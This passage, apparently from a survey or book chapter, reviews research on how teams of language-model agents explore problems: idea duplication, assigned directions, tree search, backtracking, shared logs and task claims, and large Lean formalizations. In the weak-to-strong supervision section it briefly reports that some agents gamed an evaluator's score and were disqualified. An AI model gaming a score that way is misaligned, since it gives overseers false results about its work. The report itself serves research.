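A file name is a trivial choice, so research ideas are a better test. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had a language model generate 4,000 short ideas on each of several topics. They counted an idea as a duplicate if its similarity in meaning to any earlier idea on the topic scored above 0.8 on a standard measure, where 1 is identical. Only about 200 of the 4,000 were not duplicates. New ideas became rarer over the run and had almost stopped by the end, so the model behaved as though it were drawing repeatedly from a stock of about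 200 ideas. Groups of people also repeat one another, but probably few would do so this often.

The exact share depends on the 0.8 threshold, and the result is for a 2024 model. In the same study, expert reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel than those of human researchers (5.6 versus 4.8 on a ten-point scale). Ideas that looked original individually could still repeat one another. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) cites a similar finding that help from ChatGPT made individual stories more creative but more alike as a group.

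More recent models show a smaller difference by another measure. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) used five language models to generate 219,655 research ideas in 155 areas of science. They organised the work in five ways, including one in which several agents discuss proposals and another in which hypotheses compete in a tournament. Each run started from five published papers and a request for something novel. The average distance in meaning between ideas in the same area was 0.554 for the AI ideas and 0.599 for human papers, a gap of 7.5%.

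Mixing models closed only about a third of the gap, with ideas from two different models 0.570 apart on average. Mixing the ways of organising the work helped about as much. The ideas differed from their starting papers mainly in method. About 90% involved a method that none of the five papers had used, while only 10.5% addressed a new question.

The 7.5% gap is hard to convert into an amount of wasted work because average distance doesn't count duplicates. A pool could contain many repeated ideas and still have a high average because of a few very distant ones. The human comparison also consists of finished papers, which people write partly to differ from one another, while the AI ideas were untested proposals. Four of the five models were fairly small. The fifth, GPT-5.4, was the strongest and had the narrowest range of ideas, so a better model may not fix the problem.

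### Giving each agent its own direction

If copies of a model tend to start in the same place, an organiser can try starting them in different ones. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report the most detailed test of this in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which Anthropic published in April 2026. They gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 an open problem in AI safety called weak-to-strong supervision, which involves training a strong model using only the judgments of a weaker one. People might one day face a similar problem in supervising systems more capable than themselves. The weak model labels examples, sometimes wrongly, and a good training method gets the strong model to outperform it.

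The score is the share of the performance gap recovered. A score of 0 means the strong model is no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it is as good as if it had trained on correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods on a task about which of two chat replies people prefer, and their best score was 0.23. The nine agents reached 0.97 in five days, with a combined 800 hours of agent time that cost about $18,000.

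The comparison is uneven because the two researchers only tuned existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents could also submit as many answers as they liked to an evaluator that scored them on the test data, and some of them gamed the score. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that researchers disqualified the entries they caught. The result shows that a team of agents can make rapid progress on a problem with a clear score, but it is weaker evidence of how agents compare with people as inventors.

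These nine agents each worked in their own computing environment but could post findings to a shared forum and copy one another's code, so the experiment can't show how nine agents would have done without communicating. It does show the effect of different starting points, because Wen and colleagues ran two teams of nine. Each agent on one team received a different and deliberately vague direction, such as using tools that examine a model's internal workings or changing how much weight each training example gets. The agents on the other team received no directions. The team with directions improved much faster and finished higher, though the team without them still reached almost triple the human baseline.

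To see whether diversity could explain this, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of 11 families, such as self-training (where a model learns from its own labels), combining several models, or filtering the data. At each point in the run they calculated the Shannon entropy of the agents' current ideas,

*H* = −Σ *q* log₂ *q*,

where *q* is the share of agents working in a given family and the sum covers all the families in use. If all nine agents work in the same family, *H* is 0 bits. If six are in one family and three in another, it is 0.92, and if all nine are in different families it is 3.17. Without directions, the agents soon crowded into a few families, especially self-training, and the entropy collapsed. With directions, it stayed higher.

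The evidence for a causal link is suggestive but weak, since there was only one team in each condition. Entropy over families also does not measure duplication within a family, where two agents could be running nearly the same experiment.

In smaller trials during development, the researchers replaced the vague directions with a large pool of specific ideas that Claude wrote in advance, and the results were much worse. The pool leaned heavily towards self-training, and further rounds of sampling and debate only partly corrected this. Many ideas that sounded principled also failed in practice, and agents committed to them kept working on them after the first bad results, when they might otherwise have tried something else. Requiring a fixed sequence of steps, from proposal to plan to code to full training run, also hurt results because it kept agents from first testing a doubtful assumption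 with a small experiment.

One would expect these failures on an exploratory task, but people could still name nine broad areas to search without knowing what anyone would find there. Giving a worker a vague direction is somewhat like claiming an area on the worker's behalf, and the direction takes almost no effort to read.

The agents' methods carried over only partly to other settings. When the researchers applied the best one to new tasks, with some retuning, it recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, still twice the human baseline. The second method recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made coding worse. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, where it gained half a point, too little to distinguish from noise. They suspect that their way of drawing out the larger model's preferences was too crude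 for the method to work, and they tested only this method at that scale. They also note that the agents tended to exploit features of the particular models and data they were given.

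## Choosing which branch to extend and when to backtrack

A worker that starts again from the beginning discards the correct parts of the failed attempt along with the mistakes. Workers can instead save partial solutions, extend the ones that look most promising, and return to an earlier one when those stop looking promising. Several workers can search the same tree this way, but they need a method for choosing which branch each one extends next.

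### Tree of thoughts

*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to help make these decisions. An ordinary program runs the search and calls the model to propose a few next steps from a partial solution and to score how likely each result is to lead to an answer. The program keeps the partial solutions with the best scores and prunes, or discards, the rest. Each call to the model is a very short-lived worker that receives one partial solution and retains nothing afterwards, while the program keeps the record of the search.

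One of the tests was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24, using each number once. With the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13, a successful search can go like this:

1. The model proposes several first steps. One is 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. Another is 4 + 9 = 13, which leaves 10, 13 and 13.
2. The model rates each result three times as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", and the program keeps the five best. It should drop 10, 13 and 13, which can't make 24.
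3. From 4, 4 and 10, the model proposes 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6. The program again keeps the five best results.
4. The model proposes 4 × 6 = 24.

This version never returns to a position it has discarded. Keeping five candidates does some of the work of backtracking, because the other four are still there if the favourite fails. GPT-4 had these results on 100 fairly hard puzzles:

| Method | Puzzles solved |
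|---|---|
| One answer without intermediate steps | 7.3% |
| One chain of steps | 4% |
| Best of 100 answers | 33% |
| Best of 100 chains | 49% |
| Tree, keeping one candidate per step | 45% |
| Tree, keeping five candidates per step | 74% |

About 60% of the single chains had already failed after the first step. If the chains had been independent, each with a 4% chance of success, 100 of them would have solved 98% of the puzzles. They solved fewer, so the chains were correlated, like the solo attempts at the grid games. The tree produced slightly less text than 100 chains but cost more, at $0.74 per puzzle compared with $0.47.

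Yao and colleagues used depth-first search with backtracking on 20 crosswords, each a five-by-five grid with ten clues. The program filled in the word the model was most confident about, then asked the model whether each remaining clue still had a possible answer. If the model called any clue impossible, the program went back and tried another word.

| Version | Words correct | Crosswords solved |
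|---|---|---|
| Full method | 60% | 4 of 20 |
| Without pruning | 41.5% | 1 of 20 |
| Without backtracking | 20% | 1 of 20 |

The version without backtracking could overwrite earlier words but had only 20 steps, compared with 100 for the full method, so its smaller budget may explain some of the difference. Pruning also did some harm, because GPT-4 mistook the obsolete word "agend" for a misspelling and sometimes rejected correct grids. The search without pruning reached the right grid in four crosswords, including three that the full method failed to solve, but it usually went on to output a different grid.

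These results are now out of date. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 99.2% of a set of Game of 24 puzzles, trying an average of 1.13 approaches per puzzle. Results on crosswords have changed even more. In *Darmok*, Chatterjee (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra the seven full-size cryptic crosswords from the 2026 *Times* championship, three times each and with a single prompt per crossword. It completed all 21 grids perfectly, in a median time of about four and a half minutes.

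Models have also improved quickly on some other puzzles. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) reports that in April 2026, three leading models were tested on three kinds of hard puzzle, 200 of each, and solved none. By October, newer models almost always solved hard versions of one kind, a sudoku variant called Snowflake, in under a minute, although the April puzzles came from an earlier generator. Ordinary sudokus chosen for extreme difficulty remained much harder for them. Current models can do much of this search in their own reasoning, so an outside program that manages the tree is mainly useful when the search is too long for one worker.

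### What a good score saves and a wrong one costs

A search with *d* steps and *b* options at each step has *b*ᵈ complete sequences. If a score always identifies the right option, a worker has to score only *b* × *d* options. With ten options per step, that is 60 instead of a million for six steps, and 120 instead of a trillion for 12 steps. Extra workers can't make up for the lack of a score, because with ten options per step, 1,000 workers can search only three levels deeper than one worker can in the same time.

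In practice, scores are sometimes wrong, and a long search has more steps where an error can occur. If a worker keeps only the top option, and the score is right 95% of the time at each step, the worker will still have the right sequence after six steps 74% of the time, but after 50 steps only 8% of the time. Keeping five candidates at each step gives some protection and still takes fairly little computation. In the six-step example, it means scoring 260 partial solutions.

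One wrong evaluation can make a search fail. *ARBOR* (2026) gives models a worked example in its instructions, making 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8, with the solution 8 ÷ (3 − 8/3). The only first step that works is to divide an 8 by a 3, which leaves 3, 8 and 2.67. That looks unpromising, since most solutions use whole numbers throughout. If the evaluator judges it impossible, more time or more workers can't help, because the rest of the tree contains no solution. The same mistake would matter much less with 4, 4, 6 and 8, which make 24 as (6 − 4) × (4 + 8) or 4 × (4 + 8 − 6).

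Reasoning models made a similar mistake in early 2025. When *Large Language Models in Numberland* (2025) tested four of them on a harder set of 24 games, their most common failure was concluding that a puzzle had no solution, though every puzzle had one. Some solvers for logic problems avoid this by pruning only branches they have proved are dead ends, but such a proof is rarely possible in a crash hunt or a research project.

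A good score also can't select a step that nobody has proposed. Yao and colleagues tested this by using different models for the two jobs in the Game of 24:

| Model that proposes | Model that scores | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 74% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 64% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 31% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 19% |

In the Game of 24, a weaker scorer lowered the success rate by ten percentage points and a weaker proposer lowered it by 43, so the proposals mattered more than the scores. But a Game of 24 search has only three steps, and scoring errors have much more opportunity to accumulate in a longer search.

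### Several workers on one tree

If several workers share a tree and all follow the same scores, they all extend the same branch. Monte Carlo tree search, a method that became well known through programs that play Go, offers a way to spread them out. Each round has four stages. A worker follows the most attractive branches down from the root, adds a new position, evaluates it, and then updates the averages of all the positions it passed through. Attractiveness usually depends on a formula such as

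average result + *c*√(ln *N* / *n*),

where *n* is the number of visits to the branch, *N* is the number of visits to the position above it, and *c* sets how much the search favours exploration. The second term is large for branches that have had few visits, so a branch with poor early results gets another chance eventually.

The averages change only when a worker finishes, so if ten workers choose at the same moment and each evaluation takes an hour, they may all spend that hour on the same branch. The usual remedy is a temporary penalty called virtual loss. As soon as a worker enters a branch, the program counts the visit as a failure. When the worker finishes, the program replaces that failure with the real result.

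For example, suppose branch A has succeeded in six of ten visits and branch B in five of ten, and *c* is 1. Four workers choose one after another before any of them finishes:

| Worker | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.15 | 1.05 | A |
| 2 | 1.07 | 1.05 | A |
| 3 | 1.01 | 1.06 | B |
| 4 | 1.01 | 0.99 | A |

Without the penalty, all four would choose A. Virtual loss discourages other workers from choosing the same branch but doesn't exclude them, so a very good branch can still attract several. Workers don't have to read anything else, because the penalty is already in the numbers they use to choose. If a worker crashes, though, the program has to remove its penalty, or the branch will look worse than it is.

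A tree search can still fail if different branches contain nearly the same thing. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (Au, Acherjee and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in agents that write programs to make predictions from tables of data. Each position in the tree is a complete program, and a worker extends it by editing the code. One of the agents, ML-Master, uses the formula above with several workers in parallel. The agents often wrote almost the same program repeatedly, so the tree was "wide only on paper". Virtual loss doesn't prevent this because workers sent to different branches can still write similar programs.

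The branches also repeated one another's errors. When a program crashed, only the worker sent to fix it saw the error message. In a second agent, AIDE, 46% of the programs hit a bug that had already appeared elsewhere in the same run. Au and colleagues added a shared list of known bugs and fixes, which reduced that share to 7.8%. Over 90 two-hour runs on nine tasks, the number that produced a valid result rose from 73 to 90, and the number good enough for a gold medal in the original human competitions rose from 22 to 38.

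They also changed how the agents backtrack. When the same error keeps recurring along a branch, the agent returns to the point where it first appeared and chooses among the alternatives there by Thompson sampling. The program keeps a probability distribution of how good each alternative might be, draws a random number from each distribution and picks the alternative with the highest number. An untried alternative starts with a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. After three crashes in a row, an alternative has an expected value of 0.2 and still beats an untried one in 20% of draws, so bad luck doesn't rule out a branch permanently. Because the draws are random, parallel workers would also tend to spread out without a virtual loss.

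With other settings held fixed, 33 of 90 AIDE runs produced nothing without Thompson sampling, compared with 15 of 90 with it. Thompson sampling did little to improve the best scores, and Au and colleagues think this may be because the programs were so similar. All these runs used GPT-5-mini, a small model, because repeating them with a leading model would have cost tens of thousands of dollars.

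Developers can also train agents to try different things. In *DPEPO*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to act in four copies of the same environment at once, and lowered its reward when it repeated an action within or across copies. On simulated science tasks, a seven-billion-parameter model succeeded 61.4% of the time, compared with 47.5% for the best earlier method they tested. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety, since an agent with four copies can also try more actions.

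### Backtracking compared with more attempts

Backtracking uses compute that could go to more independent attempts. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) compared the two with equal compute in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*. They trained small models from scratch on sudoku and on CountDown, which is like the Game of 24 with a different target each time. Some models learned from complete records of depth-first searches, including the mistakes, and wrote out a similar search for each new puzzle. Others learned only from correct solutions and made many independent attempts, and an evaluator picked out any that worked.

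Independent attempts did better than backtracking on CountDown but worse on sudoku. Qin and colleagues attribute this largely to the depth of the tree. A CountDown puzzle with four numbers takes three steps, while their sudokus had about 60 empty cells. Suppose a worker gets each step right 90% of the time. It completes three steps without a mistake 73% of the time, so if the first attempt fails, a second is usually enough. It completes 60 steps without a mistake only 0.18% of the time, so it would need about 556 attempts on average. If it noticed each mistake at once and repeated only that step, it would need about 67 steps in total. In a real sudoku, a wrong digit may not cause a visible contradiction until many cells later, so backtracking saves less than this.

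The CountDown result also depends partly on how the backtracking model was trained. The model imitated a search that solved only 57% of the puzzles, and making the model larger didn't help. It also wrote out every step of the search, and a version trained on records that skipped one step did about as well as independent attempts. A single long search has the further disadvantage that each token takes more compute as the text gets longer.

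With reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and gets rewards for correct answers, the backtracking model found better ways to search and solved nearly 70% of the CountDown puzzles, more than the search it had learned from. The other model became much better at solving a puzzle on the first attempt, but its attempts became more alike, so extra attempts added less. These models had at most 144 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and played only two games. The point about depth probably applies more widely than the exact results.

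Some evidence also suggests that models revise their answers usefully without writing out a search. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) tracked which answer a model preferred as it reasoned in internal states instead of text. The model settled on one answer and later switched to another on 32% of the questions, and its accuracy was 34% higher on those questions. This is only a correlation, since these questions may differ from the rest in other ways.

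### Agents that stay on a bad branch

An agent that can backtrack may still not do it. In *Failing to Explore* (2026), JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues gave language models three search games with a fixed number of queries. In one, the model explores a tree with hidden rewards, and its score is the highest reward it finds. Some branches have good early rewards that soon stop improving, while others start badly but lead to the best rewards. With 48 queries, GPT-5 reached 63% of the maximum. A simple program that chose its next position at random, with a preference for positions below good ones, reached 96%. The researchers plotted the moves of a smaller model, which entered a branch and continued to the end of it regardless of the rewards along the way.

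The researchers then divided the 48 queries among separate runs that could not communicate, and kept the best result. With four runs of 12 queries each, GPT-5 reached 94%. Dividing the budget helped because these models used long runs badly, and shorter runs forced them to start again. In principle, a single run could do at least as well, because one worker could make all the same queries.

JafariRaviz and colleagues also worked out that splitting a budget helps most on problems that a worker usually fails. Suppose a full budget gives a 30% chance of success, and the chance grows with the square root of the budget. A quarter of the budget then gives a 15% chance, and at least one of four separate runs succeeds 48% of the time. If the full budget guarantees success, a quarter gives a 50% chance, and at least one of the four runs succeeds only 94% of the time. The measured gains were uneven.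 On a logic game, GPT-5 scored 0.78 in a single run and between 0.74 and 0.82 when the researchers split its budget.

Regular summaries helped too. On a game about finding the highest point of a hidden curve, a small model's score rose from 0.33 to 0.62 when the researchers replaced its history with a summary several times during the run. Unlike the 300-character notes in Liu's experiment, these summaries kept every measurement. They listed the queried points in order and showed where the model hadn't yet looked.

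The strongest model tested was GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and current models might explore much better. The games are also artificial, with traps designed to catch a worker that commits early.

### Backtracking in research projects

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested stronger agents on real research questions. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for model use, and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation because the agent works on the same question as the researchers without seeing their findings.

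The agents did all the engineering without human help, apart from one software bug. But the authors clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Ineffective backtracking was one of five recurring failures. The others were poor judgment of what is publishable, uncreative responses to flaws in the research design, poor use of time and money, and drift from instructions.

One agent had to find a way to detect when the data given to a certain kind of prediction model no longer resemble its training data. Within 14 hours, it had considered six approaches and rejected them all, using small tests on artificial changes to the data. It had about 110 hours left but never changed its overall approach again. Instead, it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, said it was "a huge leap" to conclude from a few failed signals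 that no signal could work.

The other agent studied the personas that language models adopt. It planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but got some positive results from the first and ignored the other two. Its exploration ended after five hours.

Both agents made two search errors that reinforced each other. They rejected ideas on very little evidence, and because they tried their most ambitious ideas first, they rejected those first. They then stayed with the ideas that were left. They backtracked on small matters, such as rerunning an experiment or adding a check, but never abandoned the whole approach and started over.

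The agents could ask a separate AI reviewer for an opinion, and over about 15 rounds of revision it never recommended acceptance. They responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. They regularly used new agents that knew nothing of the failing approach, but rarely to start over. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. An organiser could reserve part of the budget at the outset for workers who start again without the earlier conclusions.

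Some of this may be due to the set-up. The agents had to produce a paper and could not report that they had failed, which may have pushed them towards negative results. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and there were only two. But the failures were much the same when Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. That agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, and had only a few hundred dollars left when it started writing the paper.

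## What a shared workspace contains and how workers use it

In tree of thoughts, an ordinary program keeps the record and decides what each call to the model will work on. Teams of agents more often read and write a shared record themselves. This approach goes back to speech recognition systems of the 1970s.

### Blackboard systems

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built Hearsay-II to interpret spoken sentences with a vocabulary of 1,000 words. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, by Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, gives an example of why this is difficult. If a listener can't distinguish "till" from "tell" or "brings" from "rings", a three-word phrase has four possible readings, including "tell Bob rings". Choosing between them takes knowledge of acoustics, vocabulary and grammar, and the designers put each kind of knowledge in separate programs.

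These specialist programs communicated only through a shared database, the blackboard, which had levels for syllables, words, phrases and so on. One program might post the word "tell" for a certain stretch of the recording, with a credibility rating. Each program had a condition describing the entries it could use, so the new word might trigger a program that assembled phrases. Erman and Lesser explain in *A Multi-Level Organization for Problem Solving* that the blackboard could hold competing and overlapping partial solutions at the same time. The earlier Hearsay-I considered one alternative at a time and had to backtrack when that alternative failed.

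In Hearsay-II, several programs often had something to contribute, so a scheduler ran the most promising action first. The system interpreted 90% of its test sentences correctly. As Erman and colleagues point out, such a system works only if it rates the correct interpretation above all the others it generates, so a blackboard system still needs a good evaluator.

Unlike the specialists in Hearsay-II, copies of a language model can do one another's jobs, and they tend to make the same choices. Many current workspaces also have no scheduler. *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (Anthropic, 2026) describes one arrangement in which agents check a common store, act on what they find and write their findings back. If one agent stops, the others continue. But two agents may follow the same lead, or keep replying to each other's entries without making progress. Anthropic considers duplicated work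 a solved engineering problem and endless replies a harder one, which needs a stopping rule such as a time limit or a set number of rounds without new findings. For most projects, it recommends starting with a lead agent that hands out tasks.

### Logs, scores and code

The simplest part of a workspace is an append-only log, where workers can add entries but can't change or delete old ones. In an ordinary shared document, a worker who tidies up may remove a detail that a later worker needs. In a log, workers correct an entry by adding a new one that refers to it.

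Every worker adds to the log, so it soon becomes too long for anyone to read in full. If 1,000 agents each add a 20-word entry every ten minutes, they produce 120,000 words an hour. Workers therefore need a way to search the log, or to query a database for only the entries about their task.

A scoreboard lists the best results so far, so workers can see what to build on. A score alone can mislead them, because it may come from an easier version of the test, a lucky run or a bug. Each entry should also give the code version, the settings and the command that reproduces the result. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week experiment with agents from 35 laboratories. The agents reported 1.92 million numbers and recorded the output file each one came from, so a worker who doubted a number could check the file.

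A version control system such as Git prevents workers from overwriting one another's programs. Each worker edits a separate copy and merges changes that pass the tests into the main copy. Git also keeps every earlier version, so a worker who finds a bug can go back to the code from before it appeared. This wouldn't have been enough to help the 41 Relay players, since none of them found the bug.

### Two workers and one task

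Suppose the crash hunt has a task number 17, "run the program with the clock in another time zone", and workers claim tasks by typing their names in a shared document. Two workers look at the list at the same moment:

| Step | Action | Owner of task 17 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Worker 1 reads the entry | Nobody |
| 2 | Worker 2 reads the entry | Nobody |
| 3 | Worker 1 enters its name | Worker 1 |
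| 4 | Worker 2 enters its name | Worker 2 |

Both workers now start on task 17, and the record shows only Worker 2. Checking once more before writing would make this rarer but wouldn't prevent it, because the other worker could still write between that check and the write.

Workers can avoid claiming the same task by using an atomic operation, which the database carries out as a single step that nothing can interrupt. When two workers try to claim task 17, each sends a command that makes it the owner if the task has no owner. Even if the commands arrive almost together, the database completes one before the other takes effect. If Worker 1's command runs first, it changes one entry. Worker 2's command then changes nothing because the task already has an owner, so the database returns a count of zero changes and Worker 2 chooses another task.

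Because workers are short-lived, Worker 1 may use up its budget and leave task 17 reserved forever. A common solution is to let claims expire after, say, 20 minutes unless the worker renews them. If Worker 1 is still running but slow, another worker may take the task once the claim expires and both may submit results, so the workspace also needs a rule for handling duplicates.

Atomic claims only prevent two workers from taking the same entry. If one worker adds and claims "try other time zones" and another adds and claims "look for date bugs", both claims succeed, and the two may run the same experiment. This is likely to happen often in exploratory search, where workers make up tasks as they go. It happens even in mathematics, where tasks are unusually precise. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu et al., 2026) warns that several agents may write the same lemma in incompatible forms, so that none can use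 the others' work. Its platform gives each project a list of milestones with human-approved wording, and agents have instructions to search for an existing statement before adding a new one.

### A graph of open subproblems

Prove2Me is a platform for formalizing mathematics, which means writing proofs in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. Its main record is a graph that links each statement to the smaller statements its proof depends on. For example, a worker may see that a theorem would follow from three lemmas, and write a proof that assumes them. Lean checks that the theorem does follow, and each lemma becomes an open problem that anyone can take up without reading the rest. When workers have proved all three, the platform marks the theorem as proved.

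Nobody can edit a statement after posting it, so a proof can't fail because someone later changed a lemma it relies on. Workers can also submit disproofs. In one project that Chen and colleagues describe, an agent's plan relied on a statement that a second agent disproved. The first agent then posted a new version with the missing condition, which completed the branch.

The open statements in the graph are the frontier of the search. A worker with no memory of the project can query the graph for open statements that are ready to work on, which uses far less of its budget than reading the project's history.

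Separate files for statements and proofs also make parallel work easier. In an ordinary Lean project, changing one file can force the computer to recheck everything that depends on it. Chen and colleagues report that large teams therefore wait in a single queue to merge their work.

### Two formalizations of Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, and in August 2026 a team of Claude agents at Anthropic completed the first full formalization.

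The first attempts failed. According to Anthropic, the agents made some early progress but soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. DAPLab, the Columbia University group that hosts Prove2Me, says the agents also lost track of dependencies and duplicated work. Dozens of agents using Prove2Me then finished the proof in 11 days. They proved about 30,300 theorems, of which the final proof uses 29,500, and wrote 13 million lines of Lean. About 7% of the non-boilerplate lines came from the failed attempts.

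The timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* shows how the agents used the graph. Before anyone worked on a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true as written, which caught several false ones early. They also checked one another's estimates. One agent had estimated that a lemma would take a few days, but another noticed that its proof required a theorem that the project expected to take months. Estimates could also be far too high. On the morning of the fifth day, the estimate in the shared plan for the rest of a major step was one to three weeks, and the agents finished it that evening. They were still changing how they divided the problem on the seventh day, more than halfway through, when they reorganised part of the graph.

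The switch to Prove2Me also brought faster checking and a searchable library, so the failed attempts don't show how much the graph alone contributed. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run, in November 2026, that didn't use Prove2Me. Its team of 1,000 agents had only general tools: Lean, Git and a shared SQL database where they claimed tasks, kept notes and logged finished work. A lead agent assigned parts of the problem to the other 999. The team finished in 28.7 hours, with a third as many output tokens as the first team and a proof one-seventh as long.

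SQL suited the job partly because it can handle 1,000 agents writing at once. Each agent got its own virtual machine because when 100 agents shared one machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart after memory, disk space or processing power ran out.

But the second team also started with much more. It received 60 statements to prove (the theorem and 59 milestones on the way), a one-sentence sketch of the classical route, the necessary definitions, and 47 lemmas that the first team had already proved. The list of milestones served some of the same purposes as the graph had in August. The model was also newer, so the shorter time is weak evidence about whether a database is better than Prove2Me.

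For the same reason, the November run is a limited test of exploration. The agents had to find a way to prove each milestone in Lean, which probably involved many failed attempts, but they knew that a proof of the whole theorem existed and roughly how it went. Wiles had no such assurance when a reviewer's question exposed a gap in his first proof. He spent a year trying to repair it and was close to giving up when he realised that an approach he had discarded earlier would work. The August team had to divide more of the work itself, since people wrote no Lean for it beyond the one-line statement of the theorem. But it too followed a published version of the proof, and a researcher occasionally told it what to prioritise.

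### Agents that choose their own directions

The Station is a simulated research community in which agents built on different companies' models work towards a common goal without a coordinator. There are usually six agents, and each receives an update and responds in every round. Agents choose what to investigate, run experiments, and publish papers that later agents can read and build on. *The Station* (2025) describes agents that built code for others to use and publicly discussed why some results were mixed.

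*Autonomous Mathematical Discovery in an Open-World Multi-Agent Environment* (Wesley, 2026) reports the Station's results on 12 construction problems, which ask for a mathematical object with certain properties, and two further case studies. The agents obtained new results on five problems, including an exact arrangement of 604 equal spheres that all touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions and a much better lower bound for an Erdős problem about overlapping sets. The agents also wrote theorems explaining how their constructions work, which makes the results easier for mathematicians or later agents to build on.

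Here nobody gave the agents a route, but they still had a good evaluator because a construction is usually easy to check. Du and Chung (2026) removed this advantage in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* by giving six agents the research questions of three published machine learning papers without the findings. Over 300 rounds, the agents rediscovered an average of 62.7% of the findings. A system in which a main agent delegates to others rediscovered 15.4%, and one that runs a central tree search found between 14.4% and 20.6%, depending on the model. The models may have seen the papers in training, but all the systems used the same or similar models.

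In this version of the Station, each agent had to submit a proposal to a supervisor agent and stay with its direction for a fixed number of rounds, with exceptions only for problems such as a missing software package. Every 50 rounds, it also had to reassess whether its work would interest human researchers. Without these two measures, the share of findings rediscovered on one task fell from 75.8% to 57.9%. A minimum commitment might also have helped Kirgis and colleagues' agents, which rejected their most ambitious ideas after small tests, but it would keep a worker on a bad branch for longer. The Station's agents spent considerable effort on directions people would find uninteresting, and they often failed to build deeper explanations on their first findings.

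### Deciding what to admit

A shared record is most useful when workers can find what they need without reading much else. *Learning to Share* (Fioresi, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which three teams of agents work on the same question in parallel. After each step, a small language model called the controller, trained for this task, decides whether to save the result to a shared memory. Each entry contains the full output and a summary of 15 to 20 words, and teams see only the summaries until they choose to open an entry.

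The controller learns from how the teams do. If a run scores *R*, and runs on the same question have a mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ, the credit for a decision in that run is roughly

(*R* − μ)/σ + β × *u*,

where *u* is 1 if a team opened the saved entry and the run scored above zero, and otherwise 0. The number β sets the size of this bonus. A separate penalty discourages the controller from saving everything.

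Fioresi and colleagues compared this with simpler rules on two sets of questions that require web searches and other tools. These are the results with GPT-5.1:

| What the teams share | AssistantBench score | Average time | GAIA score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.0% | 1,389 s | 47.9% | 1,005 s |
| Every step | 23.0% | 784 s | 44.2% | 967 s |
| Steps chosen by an untrained model | 25.7% | 856 s | 45.8% | 853 s |
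| Steps chosen by the controller | 26.7% | 882 s | 49.1% | 792 s |

Sharing saved time under every rule, but sharing every step lowered the scores. The controller had the best scores on both sets, though it was not strict about which steps to share. On AssistantBench it stored 84.9% of the steps in the workspace, while the untrained model stored 44.4% and scored slightly lower.

The score differences are small enough that chance may explain much of them. With the controller, the system answered about eight more of GAIA's 165 questions correctly than when sharing everything, and about two more than when sharing nothing. When Fioresi and colleagues trained a controller without the penalty, it saved 98.9% of the steps, almost the same as saving everything, but scored 47.4%, more than three points higher. The controller's gain over sharing nothing was larger with a weaker model, Qwen3-32B, whose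 score rose from 24.8% to 30.4%.

The training may also suit short tasks better than long searches. Each team could take at most 30 steps, and an entry earned the bonus only if a team opened it during the same run. In the crash hunt, the time of the first crash might not be useful for weeks. An organiser could keep such details in a complete log and use a controller only to decide which entries appear in the short list that every worker sees.

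## Communicating teams compared with independent attempts

A team makes more attempts than a single worker, so comparing the two doesn't show whether the benefit of a shared record outweighs the effort of coordinating. Park and colleagues therefore compared team@k with best@k on several tasks, giving each agent the same model and budget whether it worked alone or on a team.

The agents on a team had identical instructions and no leader. They communicated through a shared directory with a message log, a list of scores and a file for evidence against ideas. Each agent first claimed a slot with an atomic operation and declared an approach that differed from those already in the directory. It could adopt another agent's approach if that approach had clearly better results, but it had to keep at least one difference. After three attempts without improvement, it had to switch to a fundamentally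 different approach. This rule might also help an agent working alone, so the instructions may account for some of the gains.

### Games without instructions

On the ARC-AGI-3 grid games, teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents did much better than independent agents, though they still usually failed:

| Agents | Best of the independent agents | Communicating team | Independent agents needed to match the team |
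|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4% | 4.6% | 13 |
| 5 | 2.2% | 8.0% | 33 |

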